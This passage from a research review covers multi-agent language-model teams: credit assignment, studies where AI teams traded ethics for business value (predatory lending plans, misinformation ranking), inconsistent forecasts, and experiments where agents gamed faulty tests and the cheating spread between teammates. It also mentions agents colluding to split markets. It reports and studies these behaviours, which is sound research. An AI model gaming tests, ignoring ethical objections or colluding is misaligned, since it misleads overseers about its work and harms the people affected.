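| Harness-RL with separated updates | 42.93 | 47.79 |
| The same, with sub-agents trained too | not reported | 45.36 |

The central agent may correctly decide to search but write a bad query, and ordinary training then discourages both the decision and the query. Jiang and colleagues address this conflict with "separated updates", which send the two corrections to different parts of the network. This adds less than 2 points. The main comparison doesn't include an untrained version of the same team, so it is unclear how much of the remaining lead comes from training rather than the team's design and tools.

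Training the sub-agents as well lowered the score by 2.4 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the agents' updates interfered with one another. Developers can reduce this risk by training in stages. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot AI first froze the sub-agents of its Kimi K2.5 system and later trained them together with the central agent. The central agent can create up to 100 sub-agents. It also earned bonuses for working in parallel and for finishing, and the developers changed the bonuses' weights during training. A permanent bonus for parallel work could teach it to create sub-agents that do nothing useful.

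### Rewarding each agent for its part

When every agent receives the same reward, training can't tell who earned it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, studied a pair in which a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. They reward the Thinker with

team's reward − reward when the Solver answers alone

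This is a difference reward whose default action is leaving the Thinker out. The Thinker gets no reward if the Solver would have been right anyway, so it can't get credit for the Solver's work.

On MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, this credit beat a shared reward on all four models, but only by 5 to 11 problems. On the much smaller AMC23 test, its results ranged from 15 percentage points better to 12.5 points worse. With another training algorithm, one model scored higher on MATH500 with the shared reward (87.0%) than with this credit (84.4%).

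Li and colleagues also had the two agents rate their own and each other's contributions, which brings back the incentive to exaggerate. They limit this incentive in two ways. A separate check of the answer gives both agents +1 or −1, and the ratings can change this by at most 0.2. An agent that claims most of the credit also takes most of the blame when the answer is wrong. But an agent could still gain by overstating its part if the team is usually right.

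Measuring an agent's worth by removing it can also mislead. Suppose two sub-agents both find the fact that the answer depends on. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so each gets no credit. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging what an agent adds to every possible smaller team. Here it would give each agent half the credit. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) starts from the Shapley value, but to save computation it compares only the full team with the team minus one agent.

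Even this rough version helped. On MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, the team scored 47.0 with a shared reward alone. Adding individual credit raised the score to 47.6 when only the planner received it, 48.0 when only the workers did, and 50.8 when both did. Jiang and colleagues' score fell when they trained every role mainly on a shared reward, so joint training may need individual credit to be worthwhile. But the two systems also differ in other ways. Here the planner and the workers are one network with different prompts, so training one role also changes the others.

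The method avoids a form of the reward-scale problem by comparing each agent's rewards only with that agent's own average and spread. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes how training becomes unstable when agents with different reward ranges share a baseline.

After training, only 13% of calls to sub-agents improved the team's result, and 4.4% made it worse. The rest made no measurable difference, although some may have duplicated useful work.

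Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that removing an agent causes another problem, because its teammates then receive an input they wouldn't normally see. Their method instead goes back to just before a single message, replaces that message with another the same agent might have written, and lets the rest of the team finish. If a message leads to a correct answer in three of four reruns, and the alternatives do so in one of four, its credit is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

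A two-agent team trained this way scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than one trained with the stronger of two rival methods, averaged over five training runs. This training requires a written record of everything that affects later steps, so it suits discussing a math problem better than a task in which an agent has already sent a payment.

### When the team pursues only part of the goal

Better credit assignment helps a team pursue its reward, but the reward may leave out something people care about. The Anthropic-led study *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one.

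In ten of the tasks, an AI consultancy writes a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based these on enforcement actions by US federal agencies, so each contains a temptation that real companies have faced. Managers, specialists and interns, all played by the same model, exchange emails until one of them writes the proposal. In the other two tasks, a project manager and several programmers build software. One program recommends news articles and gets more views if it includes misinformation. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

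For comparison, one copy of the model did each task alone. In the consultancy tasks, the lone agent received the list of roles and simulated a discussion among them before writing its proposal. In the software tasks, it had extra iterations. A language model graded the proposals for business value and for compliance with the principles Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. The program's results in the software tasks could be measured directly, so those tasks needed no judge.

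When asked to raise a bank's profit from consumer loans, a single agent using Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. Shen and colleagues write on Anthropic's alignment blog that the single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers because that would be predatory, and proposed financial-health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans that refinance automatically.

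The next table shows how much higher or lower the team scored than the single agent, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendation | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused more often than teams, and refusals receive a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about 22% of the ethics gap for Opus 4.1. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also scored single agents higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams. This gap was smaller than the grading model's, which gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42.

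The transcripts suggest two causes. Sub-agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did them without considering the ethics of the whole plan. When some agents did object, others ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. In one software run, a programmer agent that had written a balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams almost disappeared in two of the three settings. In the third, news recommendation, both became more ethical by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Shen and colleagues found a large gap with Sonnet 4 but no consistent one with two OpenAI models. One of those scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and the other struggled to follow the email format.

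Whether the teams abandoned the central agent's goal depends on what the central reward includes. If it includes only the client's request, the teams did better than single agents. If it counted business and ethics equally, the Opus 4.1 consultancy would still do slightly better, because its gain of 0.55 in business exceeds its loss of 0.48 in ethics by 0.07, although there is no basis for equating a point on one scale with a point on the other. Shen and colleagues treat the ethical principles as a minimum standard, and by that standard the teams did worse.

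### Consistent parts and an inconsistent whole

Teams can also go wrong when no ethical question arises. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studied teams in which each specialist forecasts a different part of one question. Suppose one specialist gives the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning, another gives the Democrat 60%, and nobody else can win. Each forecast is reasonable alone, but together they add up to 120%. If the team paid $0.60 for a bet on each candidate, and a winning bet pays $1.00, it would spend $1.20 and get back $1.00 whoever won.

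Kotawala measures the inconsistency as the distance from the team's forecasts to the nearest consistent set. Here the nearest set is 50% and 50%, so the gap is

√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14

In a larger example, four specialists each estimated the chance that their own sector would produce the largest IPO by an American AI start-up in 2026. The sectors covered every possibility, but the specialists didn't know that, and their estimates added up to 250%. Bringing the total down to 100% takes 37.5 percentage points off each estimate, which makes the gap about 0.75.

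Kotawala proves that consistent specialists guarantee a consistent team only if no logical rule connects one specialist's questions with another's. Averaging would also work if every specialist answered every question, because an average of consistent forecasts is consistent. But a team of four would then do four times the work, which dividing the questions was meant to avoid.

The main test used 1,876 sets of linked questions, and each question went to one of four models at random. Kotawala made each model's own forecasts consistent before combining them, so any inconsistency had to come from the combination. The combined forecasts were inconsistent in 94% of the sets where exactly one outcome had to happen, and in 33% of the sets that asked for the chance of each of two events and the chance of both happening.

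Disagreement between different models explains only part of the gap. When four separate runs of one model replaced the four models, between 22% and 60% of the gap remained, depending on the type of question. Stronger models reduced the average gap for sets with exactly one outcome from 0.118 to 0.072, but 98% of those sets were still inconsistent.

The usual repair for such a set is to subtract the excess evenly, which takes almost no computation but requires someone to know that the questions are linked. Asking another language model to reconcile the forecasts reduced the average gap from 0.214 to 0.028 on one group of 100 sets. A strong central agent that could repeatedly question the specialists removed the gap in all 200 of its trials, but used about 6.7 times as many calls.

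How much the inconsistency matters depends on how the team uses the forecasts. Repairing it raised the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.115 per bet for a bettor who staked money in proportion to the raw forecasts, but by only 0.006 for bettors whose own rules already corrected the forecasts.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

Cheating can also spread through a team whose members see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each contained a faulty test, which every correct program failed. Agents were told not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

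Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of that contrast may come from the problems themselves, because a problem that is easy to cheat on would produce both more cheats to see and more agents willing to cheat. When Vaid instead controlled how many cheats appeared in the record, one accepted cheat still had a large effect:

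| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% figure is high because the instructions explained how acceptance worked. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents who worked alone cheated after reading that explanation, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no explanation. Agents therefore seem to treat acceptance as permission to cheat. Rejecting cheats offered limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. This may be because a teammate's cheat also shows how to pass a test that no honest program can pass.

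The habit of cheating could carry over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had started with an empty record.

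Vaid also placed one permanent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled "accepted". The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents that moved on to a second problem cheated on it.

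Warnings worked best before the system accepted a cheat. In one experiment without acceptance labels, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, so many of these effects may be larger or smaller in other models.

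### Separating the kinds of failure

These teams failed for different reasons, and *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides a way to separate those reasons. In a delegation game, several people each have an agent that acts for them. The outcome depends on how closely each agent's goals match those of the person it acts for, how well each agent pursues its goals, how compatible the agents' goals are, and how well the agents work together.

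In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 and the beach road 2, but congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beach road.

| | Second car takes the motorway | Second car takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes the motorway | 3 and 3 | 6 and 2 |
| First car takes the beach road | 2 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

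Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so two capable, selfish cars both take it and average 3. If they coordinated and took different roads, they would average 4. They can't both get 6, because their goals partly conflict. A car that takes the motorway when its passenger prefers the beach has the wrong goal, while one that misjudges which route is faster lacks ability.

Sourbut and colleagues measure coordination by how much of the avoidable loss the agents recover. If the cars choose well individually, an average of 3 scores 0, 3.5 scores 0.5 and 4 scores 1. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that perfect agents that coordinate perfectly guarantee their owners only a Pareto-optimal result. To guarantee the highest total as well, the agents must weigh each owner's interests in the same proportions as the owners' own values do. Harsanyi's theorem leaves open how to choose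 these weights.

Their definitions assume one owner per agent, so applying them to a team with one central goal takes some judgement. The main findings are grouped below using these definitions.

| Finding | Main kind of failure | Members of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues: training the sub-agents too lowers the score | Ability, since the shared reward favours the right goal but gives poor guidance | Different roles with a largely shared reward |
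| Shen and colleagues: teams score lower on ethics | Coordination, and partly goals, since narrow roles leave out ethics | Copies of one model in different roles |
| Kotawala: the forecasts don't add up | Coordination | Different models, and in one test copies of one model, all trying to be accurate |
| Vaid: cheating spreads | Goals, since agents that could have reported the fault broke the rule | Mostly copies of one model doing the same job |

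Vaid's result fits the scheme least well. Sourbut and colleagues treat an agent's goals as fixed, but Vaid found that the same model with the same instructions followed the rule in one setting and broke it in another. Testing the model alone would have missed most of the problem.

None of these experiments trained sub-agents on conflicting rewards, so they don't test Byrnes's concern that a planner might learn to deceive the part that reports its plans. Shen and colleagues came closest in a further test, in which they built 90 consultancies and told some of the agents to ignore ethics. Consultancies with a larger share of those agents scored lower on ethics and higher on business. The consultancies with the best trade-offs between the two often consisted entirely of agents with the same kind of instruction, which suggests that mixing goals made teams less efficient. In competitive settings,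 agents can work together against their designers' wishes even without shared instructions. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites market simulations in which language-model agents, each pursuing its own assigned goal, divided up the market without being told to collude.
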